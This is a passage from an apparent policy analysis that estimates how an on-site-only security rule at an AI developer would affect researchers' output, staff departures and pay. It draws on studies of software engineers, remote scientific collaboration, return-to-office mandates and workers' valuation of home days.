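*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a study of software engineers at a large American online retailer from 2019 to 2024, shows how such a shared loss could arise. On average the engineers were 29 years old and had been with the company for 1.4 years when the pandemic began. Colleagues review an engineer's code and leave written comments before the changes go live, so the company had a record of who taught whom.

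Before 2020, some engineering teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart, often because a new hire could find no free desk near the rest. Engineers on the teams that sat together received 23.9% more comments on each program (a separate change to the code). Most of that gap vanished when the offices closed and everyone was equally far apart. The difference-in-differences estimate is that sitting together raised comments by 18.3%, or about one and a half per program. Comments from people outside the team, whose distance had changed equally for both groups, showed no such pattern. If the engineers on single-building teams had simply had projects that needed more discussion, outside comments would have shifted too.

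A disproportionate share of the lost comments were useful ones. Emanuel and colleagues hired outside engineers to rate a sample, then trained a model to predict ratings for all 174,014 comments. The number of comments predicted to be helpful, well reasoned or likely to change the code fell by 21 to 23%. Women lost 39% of their comments and men lost 13%, partly because women asked fewer people for help when they could not ask in person.

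Writing all that advice takes time. Senior engineers on teams that sat together wrote fewer programs than those on split teams, and after the closures their output rose by 0.58 programs a month relative to that group. That is a large change, since the typical engineer wrote about two a month in the company's main body of code. One senior engineer called the results "a punch in the gut". She got more done at home, and had suspected that this was because she was teaching her colleagues less.

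The economists also ran the comparison in reverse, using the retailer's return-to-office mandates. The 2023 mandate asked for three days a week, but engineers came in 1.9 days on average. On a typical day, engineers whose team was all in one city were near 27% of their teammates, compared with 13% for those whose team was spread over several places. The engineers with local teams wrote 11.7% fewer programs a month. They were also less likely to write code that somebody later deleted (by 2.2 percentage points, where the norm is 15% of programs) and less likely to introduce a serious bug (by 1.4 points, where the norm is 3.5%). The drop in quantity came from experienced engineers, and the gain in quality came mostly from new and young ones. The earlier two-day mandate, under which people came in 0.6 days a week, had no visible effect on quantity or quality.

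A rough calculation sets the quality against the quantity. Assume that a program is worthless if its files are later deleted or if it has to be withdrawn because of a bug, and that the two never overlap. The share of useful programs then rises from 81.5% to 85.1%, and useful output per engineer changes by a factor of

0.883 × (0.851 ÷ 0.815) ≈ 0.92.

The loss shrinks from about 12% to about 8%. It would shrink further if a serious bug cost more than the program that contained it, as it often does in a live system.

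Some of the benefit of sitting together appears later. Engineers who had sat with their team before the pandemic were 3.1 percentage points less likely to introduce bugs during the office closures, when everyone was remote and received similar feedback. The company lost some of this benefit because 1.2% of these better-trained engineers left for better jobs each month, compared with 0.9% of similar engineers from split teams. An AI developer would have another reason to worry about departures, because researchers who leave take algorithmic insights to their next employer.

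These results all come from one retailer, and the mandate results rest on a weaker comparison than the closure results. Engineers on dispersed teams tended to be older and more often built internal tools, and the economists could only partly adjust for these differences. The best evidence that distance was the cause is that team location made no difference to an engineer's code while the offices were closed or nearly empty, and began to matter when people came in.

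### New ideas at a distance

Reviews and code counts are weak evidence of whether people have better ideas in the same room. The broadest evidence on this comes from scientists and inventors. *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2022) analysed 20 million research papers published between 1960 and 2020 and 4 million patents. It called a team "onsite" if all its members worked in one city and "remote" otherwise.

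Their measure of a breakthrough depends on how later authors cite a paper. A paper counts as disruptive if they cite it without the older work it drew on, because it has displaced that work, and as a development of existing ideas if they cite both. The 1953 paper on the structure of DNA is among the most disruptive, while the 2001 paper on the human genome is a development.

Teams in one city produced disruptive papers 28% of the time, compared with 22% for teams spread over more than 600 km. Much of that gap reflects differences in field, period, team size and the people involved. After controlling for these, the figures are 20.4% and 19.5% for papers, and 58.2% and 56.5% for patents. Distance lowers the chance of disruptive work by 3 to 4% in relative terms. However, papers by distant teams received more citations in their first five years.

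The finding about how teams divide the work may matter more. Lin and colleagues examined the author contribution statements in 89,575 papers. The same scientist helped conceive the research 63% of the time in an onsite team and 51% of the time in a remote one. Remote co-authors seldom developed the idea together when one was far more cited than the other, but in onsite teams this difference hardly mattered.

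These data are observational. Scientists may choose distant partners when the idea is settled and they need a particular technique, which would produce the same pattern even if distance did no harm. An "onsite" team may also include people who work in the same city but are seldom in the same room. The study is therefore better evidence about the effects of splitting a research group between two cities than about adding a fifth office day.

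Two other studies also found advantages to working in person. Brucks and Levav (2022), whom Bloom and colleagues cite in the Trip.com paper, reported that people generate fewer creative ideas when they communicate by video. Yang and others (2022), who studied information workers at Microsoft, found that remote work made communication networks more siloed, as Emanuel and colleagues note. Both studies compare people who meet in person with people who never do, whereas an office with hybrid work can schedule brainstorming for days when everyone is in.

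### Why fully remote and hybrid work give different answers

The table arranges the main results by how much time together was at stake.

| Comparison | Study | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All week at home, or office | Atkin and colleagues | Data entry, India | 18% less output at home |
| All week at home, after years in the office | Gibbs and colleagues | IT staff, India | Output flat, 8 to 19% less per hour |
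| One office day, or five | Bloom and colleagues | Call-centre volunteers, China | 13% more output at home |
| About four office days, or five | Bloom and colleagues | Engineers, marketers and finance staff, China | No detectable difference |
| Dispersed team, or local team, with a three-day mandate | Emanuel and colleagues | Software engineers, US | Local teams wrote 11.7% fewer programs, with fewer bugs |

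Only the Trip.com trial compares something close to an ordinary hybrid week with five days on site, and it found no measurable difference. One explanation is that if a team needs two days a week together for planning, advice and awkward conversations, a third and fourth day add less, and a fifth less still. The staff at HCL, by contrast, lost all their days together at once.

People on a hybrid schedule can also save writing and debugging for a quiet day at home and hold meetings on days when colleagues are in. Trip.com staff mostly chose to work from home on Fridays, because large meetings there tend to be midweek. People who are always at home must talk to colleagues by video. At HCL, employees' uninterrupted time fell by about 5% after they moved to working from home.

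The results also depend on how experienced the workers are. Emanuel and colleagues argue that studies of experienced workers tend to find that remote work raises the quantity of output, while studies of beginners more often find that it lowers quality. Trip.com's participants had been with the company for more than six years on average, and beginners had stayed out of the trial. The trial's null result fits the finding from the retailer, where older and longer-serving engineers wrote code of much the same quality wherever their teammates sat.

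Hybrid work might still do harm that takes longer than two years to appear. If juniors learn less each year, the company finds out when they become seniors. During the closures, the retailer worked around this by hiring older engineers whom other firms had trained. The share of its new engineers who were under 29 fell from more than half to less than a third.

### Which results carry over to AI research

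The call-centre and data-entry results barely apply to AI developers, because those jobs consist of separate tasks that one person finishes alone and software counts. The patent study has the same limit. The main lesson for AI developers from these studies is that a quiet room and previous experience decide whether home working succeeds, and most well-paid researchers have both.

The results on software engineers apply better to AI developers, since much AI research consists of writing code, reviewing it and helping colleagues fix it. The trade-off between juniors' learning and seniors' time should hold wherever senior people review others' work. The net effect depends on the team. Daily proximity does a good deal for a team that has just hired ten graduates but little for twenty veterans who know each other well. However, the data stop in mid-2024 and measure output by counting programs.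 Engineers who hand much of their coding to AI systems may spend their time so differently that this count no longer tracks their output.

None of these studies measures whether researchers pick the right experiment to run next, which is what an AI developer would care about most. The evidence on ideas suggests that meeting in person helps, but it comes from city-level data or from comparisons with never meeting in person.

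How a developer builds its secure rooms could determine whether it benefits from having staff on site. At the retailer, a ten-minute walk between buildings reduced feedback as much as a distance of several states did. Teammates who sat together also exchanged 14.5% less feedback when even one colleague was elsewhere than when the whole team was in the building, because teams tended to move a meeting online for everyone whenever one person could not attend. If a developer puts three members of a team in a Red Zone and leaves two in an ordinary office because their work is not protected, the team is split even if everyone comes in five days a week.

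A team split between Red Zones in different cities would be worse off than the dispersed teams in these studies, because those teams could use video, which the draft *SL5 Standard* bans inside a Red Zone. RAND's level 5 would also isolate teams from one another, cutting off much of the advice that comes from outside the team. A developer that wants the gains from working side by side therefore has to keep whole teams in one room, which limits how finely it can divide its secrets.

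### A range for the effect of extra office days

Consider a researcher who now comes in three days a week and would have to come in five. For the most she could gain, the HCL figures are a starting point. Output per hour there fell by 8 to 19% when people went from no home days to five. If each home day did an equal share of the damage, two would cost

8% × 2 ÷ 5 ≈ 3% to 19% × 2 ÷ 5 ≈ 8%,

and ending them would win that back. The true figure is probably nearer the low end, because meetings on the other three days already supply much of the benefit and because children were at home from school in 2020. About 5% is a reasonable upper limit.

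The evidence for the largest likely loss comes from the retailer's engineers. By the rough calculation above, those near their teammates produced about 8% less useful code while on site less than two days a week. But part of the time they lost went into advice that improved other people's code for years, and the Trip.com trial rules out a 10% change in engineers' output from working at home about one day a week. About 5% therefore seems a fair allowance for the loss too.

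The estimated change in output from two added office days is then between −5% and +5%, with a best guess of zero. This range is a judgement based on studies of other kinds of work and has no statistical confidence level. It should be about half as wide for a researcher who already comes in four days. The evidence allows a wider range for one who works entirely from another city. Reversing Ctrip's 13% gain from home working would mean a loss of about 12%, and reversing the largest falls in India would mean a gain of a little over 20% per hour. The effect would depend heavily on how well she had worked at home. A team of mostly junior people should be above the middle of the range after a year or two, and a team of mostly senior people below it.

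That range covers daytime hours only. An on-site-only rule also ends protected work at home in the evening and at weekends, and none of these studies tested that. Before the pandemic, HCL's staff already logged 9.6 of their 44.7 weekly hours outside the normal working day, though the records do not show where. If a quarter of such hours took place at home and nobody made them up on site, the working week would shrink by about 5%:

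9.6 ÷ 4 ÷ 44.7 ≈ 0.05.

This loss would add to any effect of working in the office, and it would apply in full even to a researcher who already works there five days a week.

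## Who leaves when a technology firm orders staff back to the office

Some staff resign when an employer ends home working, but comparisons of output at home and in the office assume that the same people work in both places. Most of the evidence on who resigns comes from technology firms that have issued return-to-office mandates since the pandemic.

For someone who likes working at home, a mandate works much like a pay cut. She leaves if

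value of her present job − value of the lost home days < value of her best outside offer.

Suppose two engineers each value their home days at $20,000 a year, and their company ends them. One stays because her job was worth $60,000 a year more to her than any other she could get. The other leaves because her job was only $10,000 better than a competitor's offer that includes home days. Employers tend to bid for experienced people, so a company may lose more experience than the drop in headcount suggests. "Who will leave? It's just the people who have other opportunities," said Mark Ma, a business professor at the University of Pittsburgh, quoted in *Return-to-office mandates are associated with an exodus of high performers, research finds* (Rogelberg, 2024).

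The argument is weakened by the ties that long service creates, such as unvested shares and knowledge that is worth less to other employers. Senior staff may have more job offers but also more to lose by accepting one.

### Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX in 2022

Van Dijcke, Gunsilius and Wright (2026), in *Return to Office and the Tenure Distribution*, studied Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX, which ordered staff back to the office in the first half of 2022. They collected the policies of 55 large technology firms, 19 of which had some form of mandate by February 2023. These three remained after they excluded firms with layoffs in the two quarters before the mandate or the quarter after it.

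The economists used résumé records from People Data Labs, a company that combines LinkedIn profiles and other public sources with data from its clients. The records include start dates, end dates and job titles, but not reliable salary data.

Microsoft's workforce would have changed during 2022 without a mandate, so the economists needed a comparison. They built a "synthetic Microsoft", a weighted average of 31 firms that had not yet ordered staff back. If Q₀(q) is the length of service below which a share q of Microsoft's staff fall, and Qⱼ(q) is the same figure for comparison firm j, they chose weights λⱼ, none negative and adding up to one, to make

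∫ [Σⱼ λⱼ Qⱼ(q) − Q₀(q)]² dq

as small as possible in the two quarters before the mandate. They then applied the same weights to the quarter after it. Any gap that opened up between the real and the synthetic company is their estimate of the mandate's effect. For length of service, the largest weights went to Amazon (19%), Autodesk (13%) and Dell (11%).

They used a similar method for job titles, ranked on a ten-step scale from unpaid intern to chief executive. The table gives the estimated rise in the share of staff with more junior titles.

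| | Apple | Microsoft | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required attendance | 1 day a week | Half the week | 5 days a week |
| Résumés observed | 29,297 | 49,083 | 2,807 |
| Share of US staff covered | 29% | 42% | 24% |
| Shift towards junior titles | Up to 2% | About 1.7% | Up to 5% |
| p-value | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.046 |

To get the p-values, the economists repeated the procedure for each comparison firm as if it had issued a mandate. Relative to how well the method had fitted before the mandate, Microsoft's gap in job titles was the largest of the 32 firms, which would happen by chance about once in 32 tries.

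Microsoft's staff also became less experienced. Tenure among the longest-serving employees fell by about two months compared with the synthetic company. The economists did not replicate this result at Apple or SpaceX, where they had fewer résumés and the comparison was a poor fit.

The total number of departures from Microsoft did not change detectably. What changed was the mix. Leavers had on average served 111 days longer than the comparison predicted, and the share with senior titles was 8.4 percentage points higher, though that second estimate is less certain (p = 0.097). Junior staff apparently left less often, which offset the extra senior departures. If about 4.8% of the 49,083 people in the records left in the quarter after the mandate, the longer service of the leavers adds up to

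0.048 × 49,083 × 111 ÷ 365 ≈ 716 years

of extra lost experience, with no increase in the number of people leaving.

The same figures raise a doubt about the main result. If 4.8% of staff left and the senior share among them rose by 8.4 points, the senior share of the whole workforce should have fallen by only about 0.4 points:

0.048 × 8.4 ≈ 0.4.

That is a quarter of the estimated 1.7. Junior hiring may account for some of the rest. In June 2022, 63% of Microsoft's new hires were at entry level, compared with 46% at the synthetic company. Van Dijcke and colleagues found no significant change in the mix of new hires, but they acknowledge that this test is imprecise. A minor problem with the comparison group is that LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, makes up 21% of the synthetic company for job titles, although LinkedIn set its own attendance policy and had no mandate until late 2023.

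The people who left tended to go to other large firms. Meta, Snap and Intel compete with Microsoft for staff, and the people they hired from Microsoft after the mandate had worked there noticeably longer than those they hired before it. The economists also estimate that the share of leavers joining firms with at least 50 employees rose by about 5%. Only about 3% of leavers had joined smaller firms in the previous quarter, so a rise that large is possible only if the share joining smaller firms would otherwise have grown. The direction of the estimate is therefore more believable than its size. Leavers were no more likely than expected to become unemployed, take a lower title or change roles, which suggests that they had good offers.

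According to Time, Van Dijcke's explanation is that senior staff preferred remote work more strongly and had attractive options at rivals with looser rules. Microsoft told Ars Technica in 2024, when the study was a working paper, that the findings did not match its internal data, according to Kowatek's *Companies issuing RTO mandates "lose their best talent"*, a repost of the Ars Technica article.

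The evidence is narrow because it covers three firms for one quarter after their mandates, in an unusually strong job market. The economists present their results as evidence about those cases, not as an average effect of mandates.

### Fifty-four large technology and finance firms

*Return-to-Office Mandates and the Hidden Cost of Brain Drain* (Ding, Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) summarises a broader but less precise study of 54 large US technology and financial firms, all in the S&P 500, that issued mandates between 2020 and 2023. The researchers followed more than three million people through LinkedIn records and divided the number who left each firm in a period by its headcount at the start of that period.

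After a mandate, turnover rose by 13 to 14% relative to what industry trends predicted, so a firm that would have lost 20% of its staff in a year would lose just under 23%. The rise came soon after the announcements. Turnover had not risen significantly in any of the five quarters before them, and tests using made-up mandate dates showed no effect.

The increase in departures after a mandate was nearly three times as large for women as for men. Middle and senior managers left at higher rates than junior staff, and people who listed more skills on LinkedIn left at higher rates than those who listed fewer. Of those who left after a mandate, 46.4% took a job at the same or a lower level, up from 41.6%. Ding and colleagues interpret this as people giving up promotion for flexibility.

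Hiring also became harder. The average vacancy stayed open for 63 days, up from 51, and the hiring rate fell by 17%. The vacancy figures come from more than two million job postings.

The two studies' numbers are compatible, although the studies seem to disagree about whether more people leave or only different people. Microsoft lost about 1.55% of its staff each month before the mandate. A 14% increase would add only about 0.2 percentage points, and the Microsoft test could not detect changes smaller than roughly 1.5 points.

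The two studies disagree about whether return-to-office mandates affect men and women differently. Van Dijcke and colleagues found no sign that the mandate changed the balance of men and women leaving Microsoft. The results might differ because their study included fewer than 2,000 leavers, or because Ding and colleagues included banks and other financial firms. An AI developer cannot safely assume that an on-site-only rule would affect men and women equally.

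A bigger concern about the 54-firm study is that it apparently didn't separate resignations from layoffs. The method, as quoted in beSpacific's *Study*, identifies everyone who left. Many technology firms issued their mandates in 2023, soon after large layoffs. The industry benchmark should remove some of the distortion, but a firm that made deeper cuts than its industry would still appear to have lost people because of its mandate. A hiring freeze would similarly look like trouble attracting candidates.

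### The five-day orders of 2025 and 2026

Most of the mandates in these studies allowed some working from home. For *Determinants and Consequences of Return to Office Policies* (2024), Flynn, Ghent and Nair searched news reports for the policies of about 2,800 listed US companies up to June 2023. Only about 10% of the policies they found required most staff to attend five days a week.

Amazon went further than most of its rivals in September 2024, when its chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced a return to five days a week in the office from January 2025. The company had required three days since May 2023. The day after the announcement, the anonymous workplace forum Blind polled 2,585 verified Amazon employees, and more than 70% said they would consider quitting.

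In December 2025 the head of Instagram, Adam Mosseri, told US staff with assigned desks to come in five days a week from February 2026, while the rest of Meta, Instagram's parent company, kept a three-day rule. Sam's Club, Walmart's warehouse chain, also called staff in. Its chief technology officer, Cheryl Ainoa, resigned, reportedly because she refused to move to Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas, though she cited personal reasons.

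Neither résumé study covers these orders, because their data on mandates end in 2023. The Instagram order would be a good one to study, because engineers elsewhere in Meta have the same employer, pay scales and share price. If departures from Instagram rose relative to other Meta teams, it would be hard to attribute the rise to anything except the extra two days in the office.

Polls are a poor substitute for such a study. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, reports a survey by the consultancy WTW in which 53% of people who could work remotely said they would change jobs if they had to be in the office full time. The departures that Ding and colleagues measured were far fewer. Applied to Microsoft's monthly rate, a 14% increase comes to about 2.6 extra departures a year for every 100 employees:

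1.55% × 12 × 0.14 ≈ 2.6%.

Some of the difference arises because the mandates studied were milder than the one in WTW's question. Much of it probably arises because considering a new job takes little effort, while taking one means interviews, risk and often a different salary.

### Announced rules and real attendance

Many employees do not follow return-to-office mandates. Nick Bloom, the Stanford economist who ran the Trip.com trials, calls this a "growing compliance gap", according to the human resources magazine HCAMag. In his team's surveys of 10,000 Americans, people spend about 25% of their working days at home, and that share has hardly changed since spring 2023 despite a long series of mandates. Bloom attributes the gap partly to middle managers. The online retailer's engineers also followed its three-day mandate only in part.

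Loose enforcement presumably keeps some people from leaving. An engineer whose manager ignores her Fridays at home has lost little and may never look for another job. Her manager could not make that exception under an on-site-only rule, because she could not open the protected files at home. Such a rule may therefore drive out more people than past mandates have.

Differences among the three companies in the 2022 study give some support to this. The estimated shift towards junior titles was about two and a half times as large at SpaceX, which required 40 hours a week in the office, as at Apple or Microsoft. But three firms are a small sample, and SpaceX differs from the other two in much besides attendance. It also had by far the fewest résumés in the study.

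Microsoft is a partial exception. Press reports suggested that its attendance stayed below the 50% target in the months after the mandate, yet its workforce still became more junior. Van Dijcke and colleagues think the credible threat of enforcement was enough to cause this. If people leave because of the announcement, strict enforcement would add fewer departures than one would expect from the attendance figures.

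### Disguised layoffs and weak job markets

Some employers may issue mandates because they want people to leave. Elon Musk and Vivek Ramaswamy openly hoped that ending telework would encourage federal employees to quit. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, denied having that aim, telling staff, "This was not a cost play for us."

Van Dijcke and colleagues doubt that Microsoft, Apple and SpaceX intended their staff losses, since none had made large cuts around that time and companies cannot easily predict who will resign. They also checked whether an ordinary layoff has the same effect as a return-to-office mandate, using the 10,000 job cuts that Microsoft announced in January 2023. Those cuts did not significantly change the mix of job titles. The result for length of service was much less clear, with a p-value of 0.05 for the layoff and 0.06 for the mandate.

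Results from past mandates may overstate how many people would leave an AI developer that adopted an on-site-only rule for security, because the employers' motives may differ. A company that is glad to shrink will not make counter-offers to people who resign. An AI developer would want to keep its researchers and would probably offer them bonuses or more shares, so fewer would leave.

The state of the job market may matter more than the motive. Van Dijcke and colleagues repeated their analysis for the 2023 mandates at Amazon and Google and found no significant change in length of service or job titles at either. Unemployment among technology workers had risen from 1.8% to 2.3% in a year, and technology firms had laid off 167,000 people in the first quarter of 2023, compared with 10,000 in the same quarter of 2022. More employers also had their own mandates, so leaving was a less reliable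 way to keep working from home.

This result is hard to interpret because Amazon had just cut 27,000 jobs and Google 12,000, which could have hidden the effect of a mandate. Still, it fits the basic account that people leave only if they have somewhere better to go. A slump in hiring for software engineers would therefore reduce departures from most technology firms. It would reduce them less at an AI developer, since rivals are likely to keep trying to hire people who know how to train frontier models even when they have stopped hiring web developers.

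### How long the effect lasts

A mandate could cause one wave of resignations and few after that, because the people who object most leave early and their replacements accept the rule when they join. The 2022 study cannot test this because it ends after one quarter, to avoid layoffs at the same companies affecting the results.

That short window could also miss departures. All three companies announced their mandates less than two months ahead, but an average job search takes about four and a half months. Many of the people who left in the first quarter had probably been looking already, and others who started looking when the mandate took effect would have left later.

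Trip.com's six-month trial suggests that hybrid work can also reduce departures for longer than a few months after a policy change. Quitting fell by one-third during the trial, but the fall was statistically significant only for certain groups, including non-managers, women and people with long commutes. Managers showed no clear benefit, which fits poorly with the idea that the most senior people value home days most.

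Remote work may also weaken loyalty. *A Wave of Resignations in the Aftermath of Remote Onboarding* (2025) cites earlier research in which remote staff gained autonomy but became less committed to their employer. People who have never met their colleagues may find it easier to leave. If so, an on-site-only rule could worsen retention among experienced staff in the first year but improve it among new recruits after a few years.

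After the employees who object have left, much of the harm to the company is probably in hiring. A company with a long-standing five-day office rule may have ordinary turnover but take longer to fill each vacancy, because some candidates don't apply.

### A range for added departures

The estimate below is for senior technical staff who now work at home about two days a week and whose employer adopts an on-site-only rule while its competitors do not. It assumes that 12% of them would leave in a normal year. Résumé records imply a rate of about 19% for all Microsoft staff, but long-serving people leave less often.

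| Basis for the estimate | Increase in departures | Added leavers per 100 senior staff per year |
|---|---|---|
| No effect, as at Amazon and Google in 2023 | 0% | 0 |
| Average mandate in the 54-firm study | 14% | 1.7 |
| The same, multiplied by 2.5 for a strict five-day rule | 35% | 4.2 |
| Reversal of the one-third fall in quitting at Trip.com | 50% | 6.0 |

The multiplier of 2.5 is the ratio between the shifts in job titles at SpaceX and Microsoft, so it reflects who left rather than how many. The last row reverses the one-third fall in quitting in Trip.com's trial, which requires a rise of one half. That rise is too high for managers, whose quitting hardly changed in the trial, and may be too low for people with better outside offers than Trip.com's engineers had.

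A reasonable range is therefore 0 to 6 added departures a year for every 100 senior technical staff, with a best guess of about 3. For a group of 200, the best guess means roughly 6 departures a year on top of the 24 expected anyway. Briefly's *Return-To-Office Mandates Pushing Out Highly Skilled Workers, Study Shows* quotes Ma as saying that senior employees were 36% more likely than junior ones to leave after a mandate. Applying that to the 54-firm average would raise the second row from 1.7 to about 2.3, which is one reason the best guess is higher than 1.7.

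The range describes the first year. In later years the lower half is more likely, unless rivals recruit by offering home days. The range should also be lower for researchers who already come in four or five days a week, since they have fewer home days to lose, and for companies whose closest competitors adopt the same rule.

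## How much pay workers give up to work from home

An employer can keep some of the people who would leave over an on-site-only rule by paying them more. The raise needed depends on how much they value working from home. Economists have estimated this in several ways, and their average estimates range from about 5% to about 25% of pay.

### How a pay premium arises

Suppose two jobs are identical except that one lets people work from home some days. If both pay the same, most applicants choose the one with home days, so the on-site employer has to raise its offer until enough people accept. The difference in pay is the pay premium. A worker's willingness to pay is the share of her pay she would give up to have the home days.

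People differ in how much pay they would give up to work from home, so the premium for on-site work depends on how many on-site jobs employers need to fill. Suppose ten engineers would give up 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 14, 18, 22 and 30% of their pay for home days. If two of the ten available jobs are on site, the two engineers who care least take them, and a premium of 2 to 4% is enough. With six on-site jobs the premium has to be 10 to 14%, and with nine it has to be 22 to 30%. The average willingness to pay is 11.4% in all three cases, but the premium depends on the marginal worker, the last person an employer has to persuade.

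A company hiring a new on-site team can look for people who don't mind coming in, but a company that imposes on-site work on an existing team has to persuade its current staff. Some of them may be among the workers who would give up the most pay to work from home.

In the year to August 2026, 62% of US full-time employees worked entirely on site, 12% worked entirely at home and 26% split the week between the two, according to the latest results of a monthly survey (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *SWAA September 2026 Updates*). Many of those working entirely on site have jobs that can't be done at home. But about half of employees with a university degree worked at home at least one day a week, so an engineer who dislikes commuting has plenty of alternatives.

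### Why pay records rarely show the premium

Comparing the pay of people who work on site with that of people who work at home usually gives a premium with the wrong sign, because the people at home earn more. In *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, Mas and Pallais (2017) found that people in US survey data from 2001 and 2004 who had a formal arrangement to work from home earned about 10% more than comparable people without one.

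The explanation is sorting, meaning that the people who get to work at home tend to be those whom employers already pay well. *The Work-from-home Wage Premium* (Li, Sauvagnat and Schmitz, 2026) links a French labour survey to social security records. Between 2022 and 2024, people who did any work at home earned 35.2% more per hour than those who did none. The gap was 12.0% within the same occupation, industry and area, and 6.6% after also adjusting for education, age, sex and similar traits. Differences between employers explained almost none of the remaining gap. Adjusting for what each person had earned in 2018 and 2019 as well reduced it to 1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

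Even with the sorting removed, home workers did not appear to be paid less. One possible explanation from Li and colleagues is that working from home makes people more productive, which raises their pay enough to cancel out what they give up for the convenience.

Cullen, Pakzad-Hurson and Perez-Truglia (2025) compared more closely matched US technology jobs in *Home Sweet Home*, using pay reports from levels.fyi, where technology workers share their compensation. They sorted the reports into 4,352 groups of people with the same company, job title, location and experience. Within these groups, jobs with some or all work at home paid 1.1% more than in-person jobs, though they had expected such jobs to pay about 25% less. The economists suggest that companies may not yet have adjusted pay to remote work, or that companies use both high pay and remote work to attract the best people.

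The comparison included only groups with at least one remote and one in-person worker. This excluded companies that require everyone to work on site, which are the ones that matter most here. If those companies pay all their staff more, the comparison would miss it.

Pay records sometimes show a premium for on-site work. The Australian research organisation CEDA found that people with hybrid or fully remote jobs have earned nearly 6% less since 2020 than otherwise similar people who cannot or do not work from home. It also cites British research in which remote workers' pay grew 2 to 7% less than on-site workers' pay.

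### Choices between two jobs

Researchers can avoid the sorting problem by offering the same person two jobs and varying the pay. Mas and Pallais did this while recruiting telephone interviewers for a real call centre through advertisements in 68 US metropolitan areas. Each applicant chose between an on-site job, Monday to Friday from nine to five, and a randomly assigned alternative, which for some was the same job with the option to work from home. The pay gap between the two jobs was also random, up to $5 an hour in either direction on an average wage of about $17. The share of applicants who still chose the home option when it paid a given amount less showed how many valued it at that amount or more.

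Some applicants did not read carefully and picked jobs that were worse in every respect. Mas and Pallais estimated how common this was and corrected for it.

The average applicant would give up 8% of wages for the option to work from home. About a fifth preferred to work on site at equal pay, though almost nobody would accept lower pay to do so. A quarter would give up at least 14%, and the estimates imply that one in ten would give up 21% or more. An employer that paid everyone the same would therefore need a premium of about 21% for nine in ten of these applicants to accept on-site work.

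Mas and Pallais put a similar choice to a nationally representative panel. On average, respondents would give up 10.0% of their pay to work from home. The figure was 18.7% among people who already had a formal home-working arrangement and 8.6% among everyone else. People who value home days most tend to find jobs that offer them, so staff at an employer that withdraws home days are closer to the 18.7% group, while staff at one that has always required attendance are closer to the 8.6% group.

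### Surveys about two or three home days

The other common method is to ask people directly how much pay they would give up. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021), in *Why Working from Home Will Stick*, surveyed more than 30,000 Americans. According to Cullen and colleagues, respondents would accept an average pay cut of 7% to work at home two or three days a week. Later waves of the survey gave similar averages. In 2022, technology workers valued the arrangement at slightly over 11% of pay, compared with 10% in finance and 8% overall, according to Fortune's *Companies won't give raises that keep up with inflation* (2022).

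Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2024), in *SWAA October 2024 Updates*, asked some people who wanted to work at home two or three days a week how big a pay cut they would accept to do so, and asked others in that group how much extra pay they would need to come in every day. The two questions produced different averages, and the second matches the position of staff who are about to lose home days. Business Insider reported its results as 7.6% more pay for people who had worked at home at some point since 2020 and 9.6% for those who were doing so at least one day a week. Younger people, people with more education and people who live with children valued home days more than others did.

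The average may be lower elsewhere. *Working from Home Around the World* (2022), which surveyed workers in 27 countries, found that they valued two or three home days a week at 5% of pay on average. Workers also vary widely. In a poll of more than 2,000 workers described by NBC Boston, about 40% said they would accept a pay cut of at least 5% to keep working remotely, and about 9% would accept a cut of at least 20%.

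Survey respondents lose no money by answering carelessly. Cullen and colleagues suspect that respondents also understate how much they value working from home, because they worry that employers might use the answers to cut their pay.

### Real offers to technology workers

For their main estimate, Cullen and colleagues collected data between May 2023 and December 2024 on the job offers that 1,396 US technology workers had received and which offer each worker took or expected to take. The offers averaged $239,000 a year in salary, bonus and shares. The average participant was 32 and had 2.4 options, which could include staying in the current job.

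The economists modelled how attractive each option was as

attractiveness = b × ln(pay) + c × (1 if the job allows home days, 0 if not) + everything else.

Two jobs that differ only in pay and home days are equally attractive when

pay with home days ÷ pay on site = e^(−c/b).

Cullen and colleagues estimated b = 1.239 and c = 0.367, so the ratio is e^(−0.296) ≈ 0.744. The average worker would therefore accept 25.6% less pay for a job with home days (95% confidence interval 10.5% to 40.7%). Adding controls for the employer and location raised the estimate slightly. The version they published later in 2025 draws on more than 3,000 employees, according to its abstract, and still gives 25%.

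These workers valued hybrid jobs nearly as much as fully remote ones. The coefficients imply pay cuts of about 26% for hybrid work and 29% for remote work, a difference that could be due to chance. People with at least six years' experience seemed to value home days far more than those with less (41% against 16%), but the samples were too small to be sure. If that gap is real, an on-site-only rule would be most expensive for experienced staff, whom an employer least wants to lose.

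The 25.6% estimate seems too high for most technology workers. About 82% of the offers allowed some home working, compared with 43% of the jobs in the wider levels.fyi data, so participants may have been looking for remote jobs. Only about 600 of the 3,351 options were fully in person, and a choice between two remote jobs gives no information about the trade-off between pay and working from home.

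The estimated response to pay is also surprisingly weak. If one of two otherwise similar jobs pays twice as much, the model implies that people choose it with odds of 2^1.239, or about 2.4 to 1, so nearly 30% would take the job at half the pay. They may have had good reasons that the data do not include, such as more interesting work. But if people reported the value of their offers imprecisely, which is easy to do when an offer includes shares, the estimate of b would be too low and the implied value of home days too high.

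### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the gap between the surveys and the job-offer study comes from who took part. Cullen and colleagues checked this by taking the latest survey data from Barrero's team and looking only at people in IT with salaries above $150,000. Their average was 15.8%, compared with 7.0% for all respondents. The difference in population therefore accounts for about half of the distance to 25.6%:

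(15.8 − 7.0) ÷ (25.6 − 7.0) ≈ 0.47.

Cullen and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to method, since people may reveal stronger preferences when real money is at stake. Mas and Pallais's results count against this. Their job applicants, who thought they might get the job they chose, were willing to give up 8% of their pay on average, while their survey respondents, who had nothing at stake, were willing to give up 10%. The confidence interval around 25.6% includes 15.8%, so the difference between the two estimates for well-paid technology workers may be due to chance.

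Whether a job is hybrid or fully remote explains little of the gap, because the technology workers valued the two almost equally. The date may explain some of it, because Mas and Pallais's applicants made their choices before the pandemic, when few had worked at home, and people who have done so since 2020 value it more than others do. A human resources adviser told Fortune that she had seen some candidates accept 5 to 15% less pay for remote work, which falls between the estimates.

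### Pay for cleared jobs in secure rooms

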